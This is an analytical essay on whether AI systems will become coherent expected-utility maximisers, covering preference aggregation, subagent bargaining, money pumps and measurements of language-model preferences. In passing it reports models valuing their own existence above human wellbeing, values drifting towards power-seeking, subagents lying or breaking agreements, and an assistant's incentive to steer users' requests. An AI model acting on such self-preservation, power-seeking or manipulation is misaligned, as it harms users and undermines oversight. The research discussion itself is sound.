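1. Compare two coin tosses. One gives the one-stop and the plain hotel on heads, and the overnight flight and the bad hotel on tails. The other gives the one-stop and the bad hotel on heads, and the overnight flight and the plain hotel on tails. The flight component has the same chance of each flight in both tosses, and the hotel component has the same chance of each hotel. Both are indifferent, so the whole must be too.
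2. The one-stop with the plain hotel is therefore worth as much as two other packages added together: the one-stop with the bad hotel, and the overnight flight with the plain hotel. (The overnight flight with the bad hotel counts for 0.)
3. Let w be the whole's utility for the direct flight with the bad hotel. If the hotel is bad in any case, both components regard the one-stop as exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the direct flight, with the overnight flight otherwise. The one-stop with the bad hotel is therefore worth 0.8w.
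4. By the same argument, the overnight flight with the plain hotel is worth 0.5v, where v is the whole's utility for the overnight flight with the good hotel.

The total is 0.8w + 0.5v. With w = 0.6 and v = 0.4, it comes to 0.68.

The proof doesn't determine w and v, so somebody has to choose them. They set the conversion rate between the components' scales, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem left open.

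Harsanyi's result assumes that the parts share the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that the result generally breaks down when those probabilities differ. For example, suppose the flight component thinks fog is 75 per cent likely and the hotel component thinks it is 25 per cent likely. They consider a bet that moves one point of utility from the hotel component to the flight component in fog, and one point the other way in clear weather. Each expects to gain half a point, but an assistant that weights them equally gains nothing in either kind of weather, so it has no reason to accept the bet. The assistant can respect what its parts agree on before the weather is known, or it can evaluate the results consistently with one set of probabilities, but it can't always do both. Parts of one program may be able to avoid the problem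 by pooling their information, which is harder for members of a society.

*A fungibility theorem* gives a reason for the whole system to adopt a weighted sum of its parts' goals even if it doesn't yet satisfy the axioms. It concerns a person who cares about several things, such as their own welfare, their family's and the survival of civilisation, and who chooses a policy for the rest of their life, possibly by picking at random among several. If no other policy does better on one of these values and at least as well on the rest, the chosen policy maximises some weighted sum of them. The proof uses the same geometry as the complete class theorem, with weights in place of probabilities. Like the hospital administrator with no consistent price per life, a person whose policy doesn't maximise any such sum could do better on one value without doing worse on the others.

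### Tossing a coin between two parts

Suppose the traveller has one upgrade voucher, and the assistant regards using it on the flight and using it on the hotel as equally good. The assistant might still want to toss a coin, so that each component has a chance. Diamond (1967) raised this objection to Harsanyi's theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*. The case of the mother with one treat and two children has the same structure.

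A preference for the toss violates independence. Let F be the upgraded flight and H the upgraded hotel, so that the toss is an even chance of F or H. If F and H are equally good, independence lets us replace F with H in the toss, which leaves H for certain. The toss must therefore be as good as H. In a weighted sum, if F and H are each worth 1, every mixture of them is worth 1.

It doesn't help here to count a fair upgrade and an unfair one as different outcomes, as Gustafsson did with the mother's treat. If the two components have preferences only about flights and hotels, both are indifferent to how the assistant chose, and by Harsanyi's third assumption the whole system is indifferent too. Fairness can affect the system's preferences only if at least one component has a preference about it.

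Another response is to drop the independence axiom for the system as a whole. *Fairness and Utilitarianism without Independence* (Ma and Safra, 2016) argues that principles for a society should come from social norms, not from how individuals choose. But if the coin lands on F and the assistant still prefers a toss to F, it will pay a penny to toss again, and then another. To avoid this, it has to remember that it has already held a fair toss and stick to the result, like the resolute player with the switch.

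A different worry about equality applies to the proof's first step. In one gamble, there is an even chance that both components do well or both do badly. In another, one component does well at the other's expense, and each has an even chance of being the one that does well. Each component has the same prospects in both gambles, so Harsanyi's third assumption makes the gambles equally good, but someone who dislikes unequal results would prefer the first. Mongin and Pivato describe equal chances and equal results as plausible but conflicting aims for an egalitarian.

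These objections are about people, who can fairly complain if the coin is never tossed, but a flight component that never gets the upgrade isn't obviously wronged. If we care only about what the system achieves for the traveller, fairness between components is little reason to abandon the weighted sum.

The parts of a system can also have goals when the whole has none, at least under a test proposed in a comment on *Hierarchical Agency*. The test ascribes a goal to a decision only if some combination of beliefs and utilities makes it the single best choice. Imagine two players who each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, with one trying to match the other. A player who expects the opponent to anticipate any fixed choice does best to toss, so each player's decision can meet the test. Their two tosses, taken as a joint plan, do not meet it, because for any goal about the final pair of results,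 some fixed pair of choices would be at least as good.

### Parts that discount the future differently

Parts that assign the same probabilities may still discount future benefits at different rates. Suppose one part multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.9 for each step of delay, and another by 0.5. The assistant weights their valuations equally and adds them. It can take a benefit worth 10, or wait one more step for one worth 13.

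| Choice | Patient component (0.9) | Impatient component (0.5) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 13 after one step | 11.7 | 6.5 | 18.2 |
| 10 after four steps | 6.56 | 0.63 | 7.19 |
| 13 after five steps | 7.68 | 0.41 | 8.08 |

The assistant takes 10 now over 13 a step later, but prefers the 13 when both are four steps further off. Its patient component always prefers the 13, and its impatient component always prefers the 10. Their sum changes because the impatient component gives very little value to anything five steps away, so it has little effect on the sum until the rewards are close. Somebody could charge the assistant a penny to exchange the 10 for the 13 in advance, and another penny to exchange it back four steps later.

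*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 with a daily discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
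| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the agent faces the same figures tomorrow, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights can repair this. The proof assumes Harsanyi's conditions and dynamic consistency, which means that the agent's preferences today about tomorrow's choices match the preferences it will have tomorrow. Suppose two plans starting tomorrow are equally good for the impatient component but not for the patient one. Only the patient component can affect how the whole compares them, so viewing them from a day earlier must multiply the difference in their value to the whole by 0.9. If instead only the impatient component prefers one plan to the other, the factor must be 0.5. The whole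 can't have both discount factors, so it must give up one of the conditions unless the components' discount factors are the same.

The assistant can avoid procrastinating by using weights that depend on the past. At each step, it multiplies each component's weight by that component's discount factor. After four steps, the weights in the first example are 0.66 and 0.06, and the assistant still prefers the 13 when the time comes. It only has to store one extra number for each component. But if it loses these numbers, for example because a new session starts with a blank memory, it will procrastinate again.

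A more serious problem is that the earliest preferences continue to govern all later decisions. The patient component's weight grows by a factor of 1.8 at each step relative to the impatient one's, so after ten steps it is about 357 times as large. Pitis considers this a reason not to insist on perfect consistency over long periods, since people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences. One compromise is to let the influence of past weights fade gradually. In an example where the agent slowly comes to value occasional play, with a slow fade it plays once, works for 14 days, and then plays every tenth day. By the first day's standards, this plan is worth 3.105, slightly less than the maximum of 3.2.

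### Coalitions that bargain

In *Coalitional agency* and later work from 2025, Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, proposes treating an agent as a coalition of subagents that keep their own goals and bargain over how to make decisions. He thinks a weighted sum is the wrong model of how an agent's parts combine.

His objection to the weighted sum uses the example of Alice and Bob, who each want as much cake as possible and value every extra cake equally. If they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives every cake to Alice, gives every cake to Bob, or doesn't care who gets them. It can't have a stable preference for sharing. Alice and Bob also have a reason to lie about their utilities, because the merged agent can learn these only by asking. "I cut, you choose" avoids this problem, because each person does well by following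 the procedure honestly.

Ngo adds that the parties can't foresee every decision they will face, so it is easier to agree on a procedure than on a complete plan. They could give each subagent its own area of responsibility, hold votes, or let one subagent choose which of the others decides. He suggests prediction markets for settling disagreements about facts, auctions for choosing between plans, and votes for choosing between values.

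Another argument is that a coalition can adapt its goals as it learns. A medieval believer might have the main goal of getting their soul into heaven, then conclude that there are no souls. A fixed utility function would leave them pursuing a goal defined in terms of something they no longer believe exists. A coalition can renegotiate the goal, for example by turning it into one about avoiding suffering during life.

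Critics reply that subagents who bargain should still want a weighted sum, because other arrangements waste something. Suppose an assistant has an upgrade budget for each trip, which it can divide between the flight and the hotel. On a short trip, spending the whole budget on the flight is worth 10 points to the flight component, and spending it all on the hotel is worth 10 points to the hotel component. On a long trip, the flight upgrade is worth 20 points and the hotel upgrade is still worth 10. Both kinds of trip are equally common.

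| Rule | Flight component's average | Hotel component's average |
|---|---|---|
| Split the budget equally on every trip | 7.5 | 5 |
| Short trips for the hotel, long trips for the flight | 10 | 5 |

The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule that maximises the product of the two components' gains, splits the budget equally when applied to each trip separately. The other rule comes from maximising a weighted sum in which a hotel point counts one and a half times as much as a flight point. Compared with the equal split, it is better for the flight component and no worse for the hotel component. If it also gave the hotel component a twentieth of the budget on long trips, both components would do better than under the equal split.

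Commenters on *A fungibility theorem* had a version of this dispute years earlier. One pointed out that a bargaining rule can choose an efficient result every time even though no fixed set of weights reproduces all its choices. The reply was that such a rule is wasteful when we judge it in advance across all the situations that could arise, as the table shows. But the best weights then depend on what the parties believe at the time, and the parties may regret those weights after learning more.

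Ngo answers that the components would have incentives to cheat. Once a long trip begins, the hotel component will get nothing from it and so has a strong incentive to break the agreement. Each component could also gain by exaggerating beforehand how much it would lose. Ngo acknowledges that coalitions have a problem with enforcement too, because later subagents may be under great pressure to break commitments that earlier, less capable ones made. He hopes that an agent might keep all its promises if it sees that breaking past ones would invite its future self to break its present ones, but he presents this as an open question. He also worries, drawing on Robin Hanson's work on organisations, that involving every part in every decision makes the whole steadily less efficient.

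A coalition might also collapse into rule by one member. One critic suggested that the subagents could simply pick a leader at random, which would produce an ordinary utility maximiser. Ngo replied that this would usually be far from the best bargain available. He agreed that coalitions can be unstable, just as countries can fall into dictatorship, but thought dictatorships tend to lose out to other countries. The critic doubted this would continue once AI can do most of the work that rulers now need people for. Ngo also conceded that a coalition and a single maximiser would become alike if they could plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess.

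These points matter less if the parts can't lie or break agreements. In the travel assistant, a programmer can read each component's utilities and enforce the rule, so the weighted sum is practical. Ngo's argument matters more if a trained network contains subagents that understand their situation well enough to act strategically, which he says is speculative.

### When every part gains from joining

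Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every part does better in a combination than alone. They represent each part as a probability distribution over what the system might do, and treat the logarithm of a probability as that part's utility. They base this choice on language model training, which rewards a model for giving a high log-probability to the text that comes next. A part gains from joining if its average utility is higher when outcomes are drawn from the combined distribution than when they are drawn from its own.

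Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the parts' probabilities, as if the system chose a part at random and let it decide. Logarithmic pooling raises each part's probabilities to the power of that part's weight, multiplies them together, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This corresponds to adding the parts' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and then choosing at random with a bias towards outcomes with higher utility.

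For example, let two equally weighted components agree that the direct flight is best and disagree about which alternative is worst:

| | Direct | One-stop | Overnight | Average utility for each component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
| The other alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.36 |
| Linear pooling | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Logarithmic pooling | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |

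Logarithmic pooling helps both components because each gives the other's second choice a very low probability, which is enough to nearly rule it out and leave more probability for the flight they both favour. Linear pooling harms both, and Lee and colleagues prove that it can never benefit one component without harming another.

With only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't make both components better off, because the pooled probability of an outcome always lies between the probabilities the two components give it. If they favour different outcomes, each gets less of what it favours, and if they favour the same one, the component that favours it more strongly loses. With three or more outcomes, every component can gain, but Lee and colleagues show that some sets of components are incompatible, so that at least one loses whatever the weights. Even when a component gains, some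 of the smaller components within it may lose.

They apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, the observation that training a model to behave well can make the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. (Waluigi is the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games.) If we increase the weight of a benevolent persona while barely changing the overall distribution, and don't reduce the weight of similar personas, then some opposing persona must gain weight. This result depends mostly on the limit on overall change, because training that can change the model's behaviour substantially doesn't need to strengthen an opposing persona.

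We can learn little from these results about which parts a real network contains. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some chance can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different parts, so we can always find a mathematical decomposition. They note that the parts in their theorems needn't match a particular circuit or persona inside a model.

### The price of a coherent whole

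| Method | Does the whole satisfy the axioms? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not in general | Cycles, or results that depend on the order of votes |
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | Yes, if the parts share probabilities and discount factors | Somebody must set the weights, and one part may get nothing |
| Weights that depend on the past | Yes, for plans judged from the start | The system needs a memory, and early preferences dominate |
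| A coin toss preferred for fairness | No, it violates independence | The system must stick to the result or keep paying for new tosses |
| Bargaining afresh over each decision | Not in general | Parts may miss gains from agreeing in advance |
| Logarithmic pooling | It has a utility function but doesn't always choose the best option | Some parts may be worse off than alone |

The weighted sum is the only method in the table that gives preference coherence without needing a memory, but it requires the parts to share the same probabilities and look the same distance ahead. Parts that learned from different data will often have different probabilities, and parts that do different jobs may look different distances ahead. Building a coherent system from such parts therefore requires changing them or overruling them where they agree.

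### The case for keeping several values

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that combining a system's goals into one consistent set isn't worth it. Living things evaluate their situation with what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad action before it can lead to the organism's elimination by natural selection. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. Evolution added more of these mechanisms, from pain and hunger to foresight and social norms, but never combined them into one utility function.

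The selectors often conflict, and Heylighen calls the resulting inconsistency "not a bug, but a feature". People eat freely when they are very hungry and think about their weight when they are less hungry. The prospect of food can overrule an animal's fear as it approaches, but if a twig cracks, fear takes control and the animal flees. When one selector favours something extreme, others tend to hold it back. Heylighen expects a superintelligent AI to keep such a plurality of values for the same reasons.

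He also argues that maximising one function is impossible in practice. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible courses, more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world has far more possibilities. An agent has to ignore nearly all of them, so it needs many local values to determine what is relevant.

These examples are better evidence for many mechanisms of evaluation than for inconsistent preferences. A single utility function can give food a higher value when the eater is hungry. An expected utility maximiser would also flee at the sound of a twig if it learned from the sound that a predator might be near. Chess programs pursue one goal, winning, without examining every possible game. They decide which moves to consider using learned estimates, which are a means to winning rather than a competing goal.

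Heylighen's point about extremes is harder to answer, because developers can rarely write down everything they want. Suppose the price component finds a £5 ticket on a fraudulent website. An assistant that only minimises price will buy it. A separate component that penalises unfamiliar sellers could block the purchase, even if nobody had thought about fraud when defining the price goal. Developers could include the same penalty in a single utility function, but only if they knew beforehand that it was needed and how much weight to give it.

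## Whether competence requires coherence

Having several values can make a system better at its work, as the penalty for unfamiliar sellers did for the travel assistant. The argument from exploitation requires that inconsistent values make a system worse at its work. Its second premise, Avoidance, is that highly capable AI will not be exploitable. Avoidance could be false even if a clever trader could exploit every violation of the axioms, because the drawbacks of removing the violations might outweigh the benefits.

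### A hundred steps

A simple model, which doesn't describe any real system, illustrates why a competent system needs some consistency. Suppose a system starts 100 steps from its target. Each move takes it one step closer with probability p and one step further away otherwise, and there is no limit to how far it can stray. It gains an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 steps per move, so if p > 1/2, it needs an average of 100/(2p − 1) moves to arrive.

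| Chance that a move is towards the target | Average number of moves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 102 |
| 0.9 | 125 |
| 0.6 | 500 |
| 0.51 | 5,000 |

A system that reverses nearly half its moves makes little progress, and developers would soon replace it. But the gains shrink as the system improves. Raising the share of moves toward the goal from 0.51 to 0.6 saves 4,500 moves, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 saves two.

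The model has only one target, so it shows the need for consistency within a task, not for one ranking across all tasks. The assistant with the £100 rule could book its chosen flight without a wasted step, even though its preferences among the three flights are circular.

Consistency across tasks matters more when the tasks share resources. Suppose the assistant manages one travel budget, and it pays £45 to save an hour on one trip but refuses to pay £10 to save an hour on another. Reversing both decisions would save the same amount of time and leave £35 more in the budget. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator has the same reason to put a consistent price on a life. If the trips had separate budgets with no transfers between them, the assistant could not make this swap.

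### Systems that notice their losses

Omohundro's case for the premise relies on self-modification. A system that can rewrite itself could remove weaknesses before anybody exploits them, and a single repair could benefit everything it did afterwards. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that such systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. One reason is that later versions will also modify themselves, and the present version will try to ensure that they serve its goals.

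In the 2008 lecture, Omohundro adds that the system has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities only if this doesn't use too many resources. Much of the dispute is about whether removing them would use too many. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's predictions, also objects that a theorem about what agents lose by not maximising expected utility doesn't directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. Bales is unsure whether to expect self-modification and relies instead on the wider effort to make systems competent.

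Grace explains how an agent's own preferences could push it towards coherence. In one example, Assistant-Bot agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for evening-only access, which is $1 more than an ordinary membership.

As in the triviality objection, some utility function fits this behaviour. Assistant-Bot might, for example, enjoy talking to the sales bot. But Grace argues that the relevant preferences are the ones that actually produced the choices. If Assistant-Bot wants its user to have money and has weighed money differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change a policy that gives money away for nothing. Grace compares two parked cars, one with a couple enjoying a rest and the other with a couple arguing about whether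 to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle the argument.

Grace also expects such a reform to leave an agent's goals roughly as they were. An agent that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to adopt an unrelated goal, such as riding a dolphin. Because the reformed agent wastes less on roughly the same goals, it will usually pursue them more effectively. Coherence arguments therefore give a reason to expect more goal-directed behaviour, even though they don't rule any behaviour out.

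The strength of this pressure is unknown. Grace points out that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and that people still insist on the Allais choices. Some odd preferences create no conflict inside the agent. A buyer that always pays more for red balls on Tuesdays is consistent by its own standards. The pressure then comes from its owner, who may refuse to pay $13 on Monday and then find that the buyer has paid $15 on Tuesday.

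Experiments on people give some idea of when losses lead someone to make their preferences consistent. Many people choose a lottery with a good chance of a small prize over one with a poor chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose that someone with $2 values the safer lottery at $3 and the riskier one at $5. A trader sells them a ticket for the riskier lottery for $5, leaving them $3 in debt. The trader then swaps it for a ticket for the safer lottery, which they prefer, and buys that back for $3, leaving them with no ticket and no money.

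Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), searched 1,036 articles and found only four that tested what people lost through such reversals. In one experiment, repeated exploitation reduced the rate of reversals from 33 per cent to below 5 per cent after nine rounds. In another, the number of reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. When nobody exploited the reversals, they became rarer with practice in several experiments, but in one that used real money they were as common after six rounds as at the start.

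The same review covered 107 articles on money pumps and found no case of anyone being continually exploited through their intransitive choices. This is only weak evidence that inconsistency is harmless, because few researchers had looked for harm. But it suggests that people can keep many inconsistencies because nobody exploits them.

### Making values simpler

A system might also become more coherent by reflecting on its values, without suffering any losses. Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes how an agent can come to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Utilitarians, for example, begin with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake may then conclude that it matters only for its effects, and start lying when that is useful.

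Ngo worries that AI systems could change in similar ways. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to value power over the world. One that values human morality and cooperation with other AI systems might come to value benevolence towards all agents, which would be much better. Training could cause these changes directly, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions that generalise well. A model could also reason about how to resolve a conflict between its values, and further training could build its conclusion into the network.

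The pressure for simplicity competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values. People systematise their moral values but rarely their taste in food. Ngo suspects that AI systems will systematise their values less than people do, because brains face tighter limits on size and data and so need simplicity more. Values can also become narrower. If a system has the goal of acquiring resources and developers train it in settings where money is the only resource, its goal may narrow to acquiring money.

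A commenter objected that an agent has no reason to rewrite its values in this way. If it cares about X, Y and Z, and some simpler value W would lead to all three, it can use W as a shortcut while still caring about them. Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to settle conflicts between them, and that a capable mind will correct thinking that doesn't make sense. Another commenter thought a mind could make these corrections one exception at a time, much as a chess player's rules become more detailed with experience. For example, an assistant might decide that reliability matters more than price on unfamiliar websites, and that price matters more elsewhere. Its values would become more coherent without becoming simpler or broader, so one can accept Ngo's reply without expecting a system's values to merge into one.

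Two studies compare language models with and without step-by-step reasoning. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) found that responses from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, matched its stated values 45 per cent of the time without reasoning and 42 per cent with it. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that reasoning made models' values more predictable and less sensitive to general social pressure, though more sensitive to risk. Reasoning also shifted their values towards self-enhancement and conservation. The two results differ but are compatible, because a model can become more predictable without acting more in line with its stated values. Neither study tests Ngo's claim directly, since reasoning before answering doesn't change a model's trained values.

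### What immunity is worth

Bales argues that full immunity to exploitation would bring less benefit than it seems. One reason for doubt is that successful institutions manage without it. Company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles, and democracies reverse their policies when governments change. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. A more intelligent agent draws finer distinctions and so has more preferences to keep consistent. (The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has likewise argued, partly from a survey, that more intelligent agents behave less coherently.)

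Circular preferences harm an agent only if something leads it around the cycle. To profit from the assistant's circular preferences, somebody has to know about them, want to exploit them and control the tickets. The assistant could also lose money by accident, if the airline's ordinary offers came in the wrong order. Bales accepts this, but notes that it gives developers a reason to protect the assistant only from sequences that are likely to arise.

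AI systems may be easier to exploit than people. Bales mentions that an adversary might obtain a system's source code, but leaves open how much difference this would make. Anyone can also experiment on one copy of a popular assistant and use what they learn against all the other copies.

An agent that satisfied every coherence axiom could not be exploited through cycles in its preferences, but it would remain open to most kinds of exploitation. Fraudsters rely on false information, exploitative employers rely on economic power, and successful investors rely on knowing more than the people they trade with. An assistant with a consistent utility function will still buy a £5 ticket from a fraudulent website if it believes the ticket is genuine.

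### What immunity costs

Making an AI system more consistent takes effort that could be used to improve it in other ways. If developers spend a month removing rare cycles from the assistant's preferences, they can't use that month to teach it to recognise fraudulent websites, which might save travellers far more money.

Full coherence can also require an enormous amount of computation. Suppose a trip comes with 20 optional extras. If their values are independent, the assistant can consider them one at a time. But lounge access may be worth more with a long stopover, and a long stopover may be worth less with an early hotel check-in. With interactions like these, the assistant may have to compare all 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and each further extra doubles the number.

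*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 result by the economist Modibo Camara that makes this problem precise. For some simple classes of utility function, an agent can work out in a reasonable time choices that satisfy the axioms. For a large class of others, it can't. It can then either approximately maximise its utility function and sometimes violate the axioms, or satisfy the axioms but no longer come close to achieving its original goals. An agent with goals of this kind may therefore be more competent if it is not fully coherent.

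Bales explains that an agent that only acts as if it maximised expected utility would still have to solve the hard problem somehow to always make the right choices. It can make the problem easier by describing the world more coarsely, for example by treating all stopovers as alike, but then it will miss differences that matter.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that maximising expected utility is not always resource-rational, or the best use of limited time and computing power. If comparing every combination of extras would improve a trip by £2 and cost £3 in computing, the assistant should use a rule of thumb, even one that occasionally produces a cycle. We could include computing costs in the utility function, but calculating the best balance between computing and everything else also costs money.

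They also cite work on how competitive markets can protect agents that don't maximise expected utility. For example, if one company charged the assistant £1 each time it changed tickets, a rival could offer the same changes for 50p, and competition would push the fee down towards the cost of making the change. This protection would be weaker on a route with only one airline.

In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) use a model of decisions in the brain to show that intransitive choices can increase accuracy and rewards when internal noise disturbs the process. A noisy system may therefore do better by choosing intransitively, even though somebody could exploit this, than by following a perfectly consistent rule.

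Arkes and colleagues describe a model of animals looking for food in winter that seems to support the same point. It has three feeding places, where an animal has some chance of finding two units of energy and uses one unit to survive.

| Feeding place | Chance of food | Risk of death from a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

At some levels of energy reserves, the animal is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. This makes sense if both places in each choice will remain available later. An animal that can switch to C later can feed safely at A for now, while one that can only switch to B needs to build up its reserves early. The choices are circular, but they all serve the single goal of survival. The example shows that choices between pairs of options can look inconsistent when we ignore the agent's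 other options, but it doesn't show that inconsistent goals are useful.

### Building a successor

The last disadvantage Bales describes arises when an AI system helps to train the next one. If the successor to the assistant with the £100 rule has transitive preferences, it must drop at least one of the three preferences that form the circle. Suppose it ranks the direct flight above the overnight one, while its predecessor ranks the overnight flight higher. The successor will then pay to change an overnight ticket for a direct one, which is a worse ticket by its predecessor's ranking.

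This creates a difficulty for Omohundro's argument that systems will both protect their present goals and remove inconsistencies in them. A system with cyclic preferences can't fully do both. Whether it should build the transitive successor depends on how often each kind of loss would occur. If someone takes the assistant through the cycle every day, building the successor is worthwhile. If this almost never happens and travellers often have to choose between direct and overnight flights, the successor may cause greater losses, by the assistant's own standards, than the cycle did. This reasoning applies only if the assistant cares what happens to travellers regardless of which system does the booking.

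Developers might also be able to fix the problem with less work, by keeping the assistant's three preferences and adding a rule against paying to return to a ticket it has already held. The rule would stop the assistant from paying £3 to end up with the ticket it started with, much as sticking to a plan protected the player with the switch. But the assistant's choices between pairs of flights would still form a circle, so no utility function over flights could describe them. Even if developers eliminate every sure loss, then, they may not have made the system coherent.

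### Coherent enough

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh its benefits. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, studies how agents would behave if they maximised expected utility, but is also sceptical of the argument that optimisation will produce such agents. One reply is that systems don't need full immunity and could instead come close to it where mistakes are common or serious, leaving their other inconsistencies alone. Bales finds a weaker premise along these lines more plausible, namely that development will push AI systems towards being impossible to exploit, especially in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

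This weaker claim fits the step model, in which a system that moves in the right direction 99 per cent of the time is almost as fast as a perfect one. It also answers much of the objection from computation, since an approximation can require little computing. But it no longer supports the conclusion that a capable system will satisfy all the axioms everywhere.

The weaker claim predicts that if many travellers lose £3 on circular ticket changes, the cycle will disappear from later versions of the assistant. A cycle among flights that the assistant almost never compares could survive indefinitely. An assistant should also be more consistent in situations that resemble its training than in unfamiliar ones, so a system that handles ordinary bookings consistently may not act consistently when it first gets access to a company's bank account.

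Recent measurements of language models are compatible with this picture. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models are coherent about the economic content of their choices but also respond to economically irrelevant features. The main failures of this second kind are not fixed in the base model, so further training may remove them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds, for every model tested, more intransitivity than random variation around a single ranking can explain. But models lose nothing by being inconsistent in these tests, so we would expect inconsistency whether the pressure towards coherence is weak or just absent from these choices. A better test would repeatedly impose losses for inconsistency, as the experiments on people did, and measure whether it became rarer.

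The weaker claim also predicts more coherence as tasks get larger. An assistant that books one trip needs consistent priorities for that trip. One that manages a company's travel for a year makes hundreds of bookings from a single budget and wastes money if it values time differently in each, so it needs consistent priorities across all of them. If developers give AI systems longer and broader tasks, the difference between being consistent within a task and having one ranking for everything will shrink.

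Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems whose preferences are complete within each context but leave different contexts unranked. For example, a travel assistant might be told to find either cheap flights or fast ones. Even with a separate reward function for each instruction, an assistant that adds up its rewards across instructions has an incentive to persuade travellers to ask for cheap flights if those are easier to find. An assistant that left the two instructions unranked would carry out either one efficiently and have no reason to influence which it received. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how to build such preferences into systems at scale.

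## Whether the stated preferences of language models fit together

Nobody yet knows how to build a chosen structure of preferences into a language model at scale, but researchers can study the structure that training has produced. They describe two outcomes to a model, ask which it would prefer, and repeat this for many pairs. If the answers are consistent with one another, a utility function will predict them. This doesn't show whether the answers would stay consistent if the outcomes or the form of the question changed, or whether they are related to how the model behaves when carrying out tasks.

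### From forced choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot. They showed a model two at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first, and counted how often it picked each outcome. Each question stood alone, so the model couldn't use its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent.

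They fitted utilities to these counts with a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The method treats an outcome's value to the model as a quantity that varies from one question to the next, with an average μ and a spread σ. It assumes that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

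where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity lies no more than z standard deviations above its mean. The averages serve as the utilities.

For example, suppose a model picks the direct flight over the one-stop 84 per cent of the time, and the one-stop over the overnight flight 84 per cent of the time. If all three flights have the same spread, the method predicts that the model will pick the direct flight over the overnight one about 98 per cent of the time. If the model picks the direct flight over the overnight one only 70 per cent of the time, no combination of averages and spreads fits all three results.

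Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models. The larger models had more decisive preferences, which changed less with the framing of the question. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1 per cent of the time. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of cases, because two of the eight possible ways to answer the three comparisons form a cycle.

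*Utility Engineering* concludes that language models acquire systems of values as they get larger, including unintended ones. In some of its tests, models valued their own existence above human wellbeing. Its best argument is that the procedure doesn't force separate answers to agree, so the agreement must come from the model. The researchers also retrained a model to match the values of a citizen assembly. This reduced the model's political biases, and the change carried over to scenarios outside the training.

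Mazeika and colleagues call preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. This definition leaves out independence and continuity, which preference coherence also requires. The researchers take greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but forced choices are a weak test of it, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't show a preferential gap between two outcomes.

### Choices with consequences

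A model asked whether it would rather have a parrot or a kayak receives neither, so its answer doesn't affect what happens next. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices that did affect what they did next. For example, a model might choose between two Quora questions and then answer the one it picked, or choose between two pieces of professional work and then start the one it picked.

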